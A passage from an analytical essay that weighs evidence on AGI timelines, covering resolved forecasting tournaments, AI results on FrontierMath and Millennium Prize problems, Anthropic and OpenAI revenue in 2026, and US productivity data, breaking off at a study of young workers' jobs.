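| The best ECI score rises by less than 10 points in a year | End of 2028 | 10% | 40% | 4 to 1 for generalists | 1.5 to 1 for insiders |
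| Ten times the compute, with the same methods, adds at least 10 points | End of 2028 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 for insiders | 1.5 to 1 for generalists |

Suppose the best score rises by 20 points in 2027 and the company says nothing about compute. If the company used 25 times as much as for the previous best model, ordinary scaling would explain the whole gain, and companies would run short of chips if they tried to repeat that increase in compute for many years. That result should barely change a generalist's view. If the company used only three times as much, about 13 points would have come from better methods, twice what algorithms now contribute in a year. Insiders predict a jump like that once AI speeds up research, so this result should favour their view by perhaps five to one. The table's three to one is a compromise between these cases. An independent estimate of the compute, based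 on the data centre's chips and power use, would show which case is closer to the truth.

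## Resolved forecasts on mathematics and benchmarks

Most of the tests proposed so far will not produce results before 2027. But some older AI forecasts have already resolved, and superforecasters did clearly worse than specialists on those.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' accuracy on them.

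Three of the four questions were about AI's performance on the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

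| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 for experts |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 for experts |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 for experts |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 for experts |

For the olympiad, the experts gave an AI gold medal a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the result favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Had no AI won gold by then, the ratio would have been 97.7 ÷ 91.4, which favours the superforecasters by only about 1.07. The experts also did badly, since anyone who had given the gold medal even odds would have beaten them by a ratio of nearly six to one.

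A reasonable judgement is that the four results together should shift trust from the superforecasters to the AI experts by a ratio of five to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one, but that counts much of the same evidence four times, because all four results depended on language models improving quickly.

Even that shift barely changes the probability of early AGI. In 2022, the tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts, who did better on the benchmarks, gave it 9%. Someone who trusted both groups equally would average the two forecasts to get 5%. After an update of five to one in the experts' favor, they would give the experts' forecast five-sixths of the weight and get just under 8%.

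Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, which could easily be chance. One reason is that experts were further off on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' forecast and 60 times the real amount. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI that tendency happened to make their forecasts better. The same tendency is a reason to give insiders' forecasts somewhat less weight.

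Individual members of both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the recent trend. This mildly favors insiders, who often extend trends, but the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. A rule that predicted no change was just as hard for individuals to beat.

The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-run risks. The tournament therefore gives little guidance about whose views of the distant future to trust.

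### FrontierMath and hard coding problems

LEAP's forecasts are more recent but have been no more accurate. In 2025, only 23% of the panel's experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Models had nearly saturated it by September 2026.

Progress was fastest on Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives as 98%. Epoch AI corrected the problems between the two scores and reduced the set from 50 to 43, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if errors had made half of the original problems impossible to get right, a 5% score would have meant solving only 10% of the others.

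The median expert's forecast for the hard coding problems in LiveCodeBench Pro proved wrong even sooner, but a quarter of superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics. That could be more informative than comparing the medians of two groups that mostly agree, although the 2022 tournament suggests that accurate short-run forecasters may not agree about the long run.

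### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one. In 2025 LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the median expert gave a 20.4% chance by 2030 and the median superforecaster 20.5%. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%.

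Since September 2026, mathematicians and AI companies have announced four results on these problems. Most come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step.

| Result | Announced | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean proof published, but it differs from the written one |
| Yang–Mills theory in physics (OpenAI) | 26 October | The 1,147-page proof is still secret |
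| Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude) | 20 November | Lean specialists have certified the proof |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force on the fluid (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | Awaiting an outside check |

The Riemann proof is the best established. It consists of 17 million lines of code, too many for anyone to read. In the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists say they used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran the proof through several checking programs written by different people. James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

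A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for the first Navier–Stokes proof does not match its paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

None of this has resolved LEAP's question. The Clay institute recognises a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. If a journal publishes the proof in 2027, recognition could come in 2029, but it took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. The 2030 question might therefore resolve negatively even though the proof already exists.

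Some panellists may have given low probabilities because they knew these rules. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who worked on LEAP, gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The 2040 forecasts are a fairer test, because by then the wait should hardly matter. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help with an accepted solution within 15 years, and a proof that specialists consider correct arrived in less than two. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less, so a positive resolution would favour the optimists by at least 2.7 to one. The 2030 forecasts cannot show whether experts or superforecasters were better, because the two groups' medians were almost identical.

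These proofs are much better evidence of AI's technical ability than of its research judgement, which the insider case also requires, because people chose the problems and, in one case, the approach. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems after hearing rumours that two had been solved. The agents found their solution in about 88 hours.

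A Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), sets a stricter test by requiring AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge's proof would probably not count, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution might.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

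On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI claims that the model fully solved just under 6% of the problems it attempted.

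Many of the results still lack independent confirmation. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three preprints over a sign error the day after the release and revised 14 others. The number of withdrawals could easily rise as specialists read more of the 722 papers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the findings.

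At least one claim has since gained outside support. OpenAI claims in a manuscript that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, because it puts the real part of every non-trivial zero at exactly 1/2. If Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis is correct, OpenAI's claim is therefore true even if its own argument fails.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Including failed attempts at the same price would raise this about elevenfold, still far less than a mathematician's yearly salary. OpenAI says that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly every paper. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more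 results on major math problems*.

### When AI will match superforecasters

Superforecasters sometimes predict faster progress than experts and the public do. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In LEAP results the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

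Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, argues that this does not make superforecasters optimistic about AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them considered the test too easy for AI. The AI systems now answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. ForecastBench also tests several systems every two weeks, so one might eventually win by luck.

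The last objection is sound. If 50 systems each had an independent 2% chance of beating the baseline by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. But luck could not explain a lead that lasted for hundreds of new questions. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in people believing that its forecasters are still better than AI.

By mid-2026, the best AI forecasters were already close to the best human ones. People took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, and an AI came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI forecasters were about five points behind top professionals on Metaculus's scale. At the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, they would catch up around the start of 2027. Metaculus forecasters gave a 95% chance that an AI would win the cup before 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's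 *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that Nate Silver had earlier expected parity to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected it to take one or two. Cowen's forecast looks much better so far.

AI parity with human forecasters would be weak evidence about AGI timelines, because both sides expect it soon. Whether AI then pulls ahead is more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. As a rough judgement, a clear AI lead over the best human teams on such questions by the end of 2028 is 60% likely if insiders are right about AGI and 35% likely if generalists are, so it would favour insiders by 1.7 to one. The ratio is low because Narayanan and Kapoor could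 be right about the limits of forecasting even if AGI arrived in 2028.

### What the errors mean for AGI dates

A forecaster can underestimate a benchmark score because AI improves faster than they expected or because the test requires less general ability than they thought. Only the first is a reason to forecast an earlier date for AGI.

Generalists have some evidence that they made the second mistake. Astra almost saturated the hardest FrontierMath problems but scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that involve several steps and applications. Live Science reports that it also ranked well below its predecessor's position on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Astra did extremely well on the ARC Prize Foundation's test of learning in unfamiliar environments, but the foundation says that saturating the test is not proof of AGI.

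But this explanation is less convincing for research mathematics. An exam can turn out to be easier than it looked, but mathematicians had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Insiders can also object that anyone who dismisses each test as unimportant after an AI passes it will never have to change their AGI forecast.

The 2022 figures cannot settle this argument because they don't show how much an early gold medal should have changed a forecaster's estimate for AGI. Suppose a superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025 and a 1% chance of AGI by 2030. If AGI by 2030 was possible only after an early gold medal, the win should have raised the probability of AGI to 1 ÷ 2.3, or 43%. If the medal was irrelevant to AGI, the probability should have stayed at 1%.

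By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters had seen the olympiad result and still put AGI in 2047, so they evidently gave that result little weight. They had not yet seen AI solve famous open problems. If their median date does not move in the next survey, they must believe that even solving such problems is a poor guide to how well AI can do other desk work.

### Research mathematics that would still separate the two sides

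Another famous proof by AI would now be weak evidence, since generalists and insiders both have reason to expect more of them. Better tests would let people outside the laboratories choose the problem, or ask AI for something that software cannot check. The probabilities below are rough judgements that assume outside mathematicians have access to the models and there is no deliberate slowdown.

| Result | Deadline | Insiders | Generalists | If it happens | If it does not |
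|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves at least half of 100 open problems that independent mathematicians chose in advance | End of 2027 | 55% | 25% | About 2 to 1 for insiders | 1.7 to 1 for generalists |
| AI alone writes an explanation of the Riemann proof that a panel of number theorists finds clear and correct | End of 2027 | 75% | 45% | 1.7 to 1 for insiders | About 2 to 1 for generalists |
| AI proposes a new mathematical theory on its own initiative, and at least 20 papers by outside mathematicians build on it | End of 2028 | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 for insiders | 2 to 1 for generalists |
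| The Clay institute recognises a solution that AI substantially helped to find | End of 2030 | 50% | 45% | About even | About even |

Explaining the Riemann proof would be a harder test than it sounds. Alpöge warned that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft guide to the methods, so the panel would have to check that the AI had not simply rewritten it.

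The new theory is the best test because AI would have to decide what was worth studying without a checker to verify its choice. But mathematicians can take years to adopt a new idea, so if only a few papers had appeared by the end of 2028 and their number was rising quickly, the result should count for less than two to one in the generalists' favor.

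## Revenue of the leading AI companies

Revenue is a better guide to what AI is worth in ordinary work than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be, because customers choose the tasks and pay for them. It is also harder to inflate than a benchmark score, because a company can train its models on problems like those in a test but can't easily make thousands of firms keep paying for something useless. Revenue is also directly relevant to diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and jobs, which many generalists expect to be slow.

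Revenue doesn't exactly measure how much work AI does, though. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of data its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A failed attempt can therefore cost a customer as much as a successful one, and an agent that takes longer over each job brings in more money.

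### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published detailed accounts in its IPO prospectus in October 2026. Financial Express reports the yearly revenue figures and the total for the first half of 2026, $16.3 billion. The quarterly figures come from an amended filing, described in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

| Period | Revenue | Compared with the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
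| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed very sharply in the third quarter, from a pace that would multiply revenue about 36 times in a year to one that would multiply it 4.6 times, which is still extraordinary for a company this size. The total for 2026 will not show the slowdown, because even if sales stay at October's level until the end of the year, revenue will be about $53 billion, nearly 12 times the 2025 figure.

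Run-rate figures are more recent but less reliable. Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's announcements, which put its run-rate revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, over $30 billion in early April and over $47 billion in May. It was $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The annualized growth rate is nearly fivefold based on October alone, but only a little over threefold based on the period since May.

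### OpenAI's leaked figures

OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from leaks. It had $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the exact gap between their revenues is not very informative. But both grew by about half that quarter, so neither can have grown mainly by taking the other's customers.

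Reports of OpenAI's run rate conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* gives $50 billion for the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue better, since $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, notes that other companies may base theirs on as little as a single day's sales.

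If the lower figure is right, OpenAI's sales stopped growing in October and November and ended nearly 20% below its plan. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model.

### How the revenue anchor works

The AI Futures Project's revenue anchor for the Automated Coder extends a trend in which the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

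future revenue = present revenue × 10^(ECI points gained ÷ 15)

The best models gain about 15 points a year, so the formula implies that revenue grows tenfold a year. The forecasters instead assumed five- to sevenfold annual growth, and at that rate revenue would grow tenfold for every 18 to 21 points, roughly.

Linking revenue to capability instead of the date lets the forecast change if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. But the formula leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that a company uses to serve customers. A company could raise its revenue just by moving chips from research to serving customers.

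The forecasters have to guess how much revenue should correspond to an Automated Coder, because economics provides no way to derive it. A guess that is a third of the correct figure makes the forecast about seven months too early if revenue grows sixfold a year, and 19 months too early if revenue only doubles each year. Sixfold annual growth from October's run rate would bring Anthropic's revenue to about $490 billion a year by November 2027, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder.

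### Sixfold growth or doubling

Second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion equals an annual rate of $46 billion. That rate would reach about $277 billion by mid-2027 if it grew sixfold, or about $92 billion if it doubled.

The first result since then, an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter, was closer to the sixfold path ($72 billion) than to the doubling path ($55 billion). In the fourth quarter, the sixfold path reaches $113 billion and the doubling path reaches $65 billion. October's run rate of $81 billion lies between them, so on present evidence the AI Futures Project was right to expect a slowdown but may have underestimated it.

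### What could make revenue misleadingly high

Much of Anthropic's growth has come from Claude Code, its coding agent, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. PitchBook warns that the company's revenue base would narrow if business spending on coding levelled off before other uses grew. For AGI timelines, the problem is that coding sales are weak evidence of AI's usefulness in accountancy or law. Suppose employers spend $1.5 trillion a year on programmers worldwide and would pay a fifth as much for AI that did the same work. Coding sales would then reach at most about $300 billion a year, and any further revenue would have to come from other jobs.

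Dependence on a few customers matters less. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%. If all five left at once, growth at the third quarter's pace would make up the loss in a little over two months. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 IPO prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Losing that revenue would hardly change the trend either.

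A more serious worry is that suppliers are financing the boom. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its IPO, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia are each buying $10 billion, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC are buying the rest. Several of these companies sell Anthropic chips or cloud services. Anthropic could also issue up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom.

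Money that Nvidia pays for Anthropic's shares is not Anthropic's revenue, but it becomes Nvidia's revenue if Anthropic spends it on Nvidia's chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's August update trusted the revenue anchor least of the three, arguing that revenue could keep rising on financing terms "with capability sitting still." That objection is therefore much stronger against using Nvidia's sales as an indicator, as *Five Hinge-Questions* does, than against using Anthropic's revenue.

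Investors' money can still inflate an AI company's sales indirectly, by letting it charge less than its costs or by funding start-ups that buy its models. OpenAI looks more exposed to the first problem. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic lost $567 million on $17 billion of revenue, and its adjusted profit margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable donations, was 15%. Anthropic's customers are covering most of its costs, so cheap capital can't explain most of its sales.

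### What could make revenue misleadingly low

Competition can hold revenue down while AI keeps improving. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Growth of 52% a quarter is equivalent to 5.3 times a year, just inside the range the AI Futures Project assumed. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, and Google and Amazon have released new models since late November. If several companies offer nearly equal models, customers could get far more work done without any company earning much more.

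The other limit is computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to computing power bought at short notice, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. A company that pays extra for computing power probably has more demand than it can serve, so its revenue partly reflects how much computing power it can get.

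In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 13 times as high as a year earlier, but its spending on computing was only 4.3 times as high, so its revenue per dollar of computing roughly tripled. That ratio can't keep rising so fast for many years, and it fell in the third quarter. If Anthropic's computing power now grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the world's total, sixfold annual revenue growth would require revenue per unit of computing power to grow 1.8-fold a year. Price competition makes that difficult.

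High revenue is more informative than low revenue. Low revenue could mean that AI isn't useful enough, but it could also mean that AI is cheap or that chips are scarce.

### Spending that depends on future sales

Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and that much of the rest runs to 2045. October's revenue run rate would cover the first year's payments, but not staff and other costs as well. About $452 billion is due before the end of 2030, or roughly $120–140 billion a year after September 2027. Anthropic could cover that if its revenue doubled once more. It could therefore pay for its commitments this decade with growth that many generalists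 would accept, even though the total looks like a bet on AGI.

OpenAI is taking a bigger risk. It has committed to spending around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. If it has to spread the payments evenly over the next four years, the yearly bill would be almost four times its present run rate.

Revenue pays for the next training runs, so it is a cause of AI progress as well as a sign of it. Investors can cover a shortfall for a while, and they paid Anthropic and its selling shareholders $107.3 billion in the November deals. But if sales stalled for a year or two, investors would probably put in less, and the slowdown in computing power that 80,000 Hours expects around 2030 could come sooner.

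### Whether fast growth refutes slow diffusion

Slow-diffusion forecasters' predictions about adoption and investment can be compared with these results, although neither is the same as revenue. In LEAP's 2025 survey, the median expert forecast $260 billion of private investment in AI worldwide in 2030. Anthropic raised a quarter of that amount, $65 billion, in a single round in May 2026. The panel clearly underestimated investment in AI, though investors can be wrong about what AI will do.

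The same panel's median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a single year, which is compatible with that forecast if firms that already use AI are using much more of it. Much of the revenue growth does seem to have come from existing customers. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which tracks their spending, was about 900%. If the measure covers all its customers, those who were already buying a year earlier now spend nine times as much and provide around 70% of revenue. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year also rose from about 950 to 11,900, although some of those were probably smaller customers who increased their spending.

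The amounts are also still small compared with the whole economy. Anthropic's October run rate is less than 0.3% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. A firm can also buy a lot of Claude without reorganising, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

Even so, the growth should have surprised people who expect slow diffusion. As a rough judgement, an increase from $4.6 billion in 2025 to more than $50 billion in 2026 was twice as likely if diffusion is fast as if it is slow. It is weaker evidence about the date of AGI, since so much of the growth came from coding. But sales can't keep growing sixfold a year and remain a small part of the economy. Two more years at that rate would take Anthropic's sales from $81 billion to $2.9 trillion.

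### Revenue levels for 2027 and 2028

The table uses the leading AI developer's fourth-quarter revenue, multiplied by four. For developers such as Google that also sell other products, only AI revenue would count. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so it will have to publish quarterly accounts and nobody will need to rely on leaked run rates. The percentages are rough judgements that assume no deliberate slowdown.

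| Annual rate of revenue | Date | Insiders | Generalists | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $150 billion | End of 2027 | 15% | 40% | Nearly 3 to 1 for generalists |
| $150–300 billion | End of 2027 | 35% | 42% | 1.2 to 1 for generalists |
| $300–500 billion | End of 2027 | 30% | 14% | About 2 to 1 for insiders |
| Above $500 billion | End of 2027 | 20% | 4% | 5 to 1 for insiders |
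| Below $250 billion | End of 2028 | 12% | 45% | Nearly 4 to 1 for generalists |
| $250–700 billion | End of 2028 | 28% | 40% | 1.4 to 1 for generalists |
| $700 billion to $1.5 trillion | End of 2028 | 30% | 12% | 2.5 to 1 for insiders |
| Above $1.5 trillion | End of 2028 | 30% | 3% | 10 to 1 for insiders |

If revenue doubled each year from the third quarter of 2026, it would reach about $160 billion at the end of 2027 and $320 billion a year later. Tripling each year would give about $270 billion and $800 billion. Both paths fall in the same row for 2027, so the 2028 result should be much more useful for distinguishing between generalist and insider timelines.

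Revenue at the bottom of the range should count for less as evidence for the generalists if the company kept most of its chips for its own research. A company with AI that could replace its researchers might earn more in the long run by using that AI to develop the next model than by renting it to customers.

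## Productivity and entry-level jobs

If customers buy AI because it does useful work, output per hour should eventually rise across the economy, and employers should need fewer people for some jobs. In late 2026 there is little sign of faster productivity growth, and the evidence that employers need fewer people is disputed. This is weak evidence against the insiders, because under most short-timeline models national statistics wouldn't change much before 2028 either.

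### When each view expects the figures to change

Insiders expect AI companies to automate their own work first, and these companies employ few people. Even after OpenAI's planned hiring, it and Anthropic together would employ fewer than one in 10,000 of the roughly 167 million people in the American labour force. If both replaced their entire staff with AI, the unemployment rate would not visibly change. Banks and law firms would have no new product to buy until AI could do their work too, and adopting it would then take time. A forecast of AGI in 2028 is therefore consistent with ordinary growth figures until then.

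Forecasters who expect slow diffusion think the change will take decades, and usually cite electricity, but the analogy is too loose to favour either side. A San Francisco Fed (2026) timeline dates commercial electric lighting to 1879 and the transformation of factories by electric motors to the 1920s. The same wait of about 40 years would put AI's productivity surge in the 2060s if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, but in the 2030s if counted from modern machine learning, which the timeline dates to the 1990s. The timeline has question marks in place of a date for AI's surge.

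### American productivity in late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew at an annualised rate of 3.6%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) reports equivalent figures of 4.9% and 1.9% for the third quarter of 2025. The quarterly rate fell sharply between the two years while the yearly rate rose slightly, so the yearly rate is the better measure for detecting an effect of AI.

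The productivity figure can change after publication. On 25 November the government raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, largely because of new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The productivity figure came out before that revision and will probably rise too.

Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Almost half of this faster period came before ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, whose effect seems small so far.

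Some of those causes don't involve anyone working better. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that stricter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction. Output per hour is relatively low in those industries, so the national average rises when they shrink. Heavy investment also raises output per hour by giving each worker more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) adjusts for that extra equipment, and the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* describes recent TFP growth as relatively modest.

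The productivity gains are also concentrated in part of the economy. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but that AI adoption explained little of the national pickup. In a related Kansas City Fed (2026) chart, the weaker industries, which make up about 64% of the economy, together contributed nothing to productivity growth after 2022. If AI were already doing a large share of office work, the gains should be much more widespread.

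GDP is a worse indicator than productivity because building data centres raises GDP before the AI inside them does any work. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the construction boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the equipment is imported. With the rise in share prices included, the estimated effect was a 0.6% increase in GDP and a fall in unemployment of about 0.3 percentage points. AI investment may therefore be creating more jobs now than AI is destroying. Furman also sees possible signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large."

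According to BMO Economics, most private-sector economists think generative AI will add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Anthropic's researchers put the potential gain at 1.0 to 1.2 points, down from an earlier 1.8. Anthropic has an interest in a high figure, but present data can't refute its estimate, because the estimate describes what AI could add as more firms adopt it.

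### Many users, small effects

By May 2026, 52% of American employees used AI at work, up from 21% in 2023, according to a Gallup survey cited in Dir.bg's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026). The article also describes a survey of nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. About 78% of their firms used AI, but the executives thought it had added only 0.2% to yearly productivity growth over three years and had left employment essentially unchanged.

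These results are easy to reconcile, because the number of users is only one part of the calculation:

gain in output per hour ≈ share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent with it × extra output in those hours

Suppose half of all workers use AI for a tenth of their hours and produce a third more in that time. National productivity rises by 1.7%, or just under 0.6% a year if the change takes three years. If the same workers used AI for half of their hours and produced twice as much in that time, the gain would be 25%, or nearly 8% a year over the same three years. The second case could follow the first without any new users, so the change would not show up in adoption surveys.

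Adoption is much lower in the Census Bureau's survey of American firms, rising from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Most American firms are small, which may explain part of the difference from the executives' survey. Adoption will reach 50% in early 2031 if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or around the end of 2029 if it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. Both dates are compatible with slow diffusion and with AGI in 2028.

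In McKinsey's survey, 37% of firms reported an effect of AI on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier. This favours the generalists only slightly, because the share would not change if a firm's gain grew from 1% of earnings to 10%.

### The 19% gap for young workers

The best evidence that AI is affecting jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, and sorted occupations into five equal groups by how exposed their tasks were to AI.

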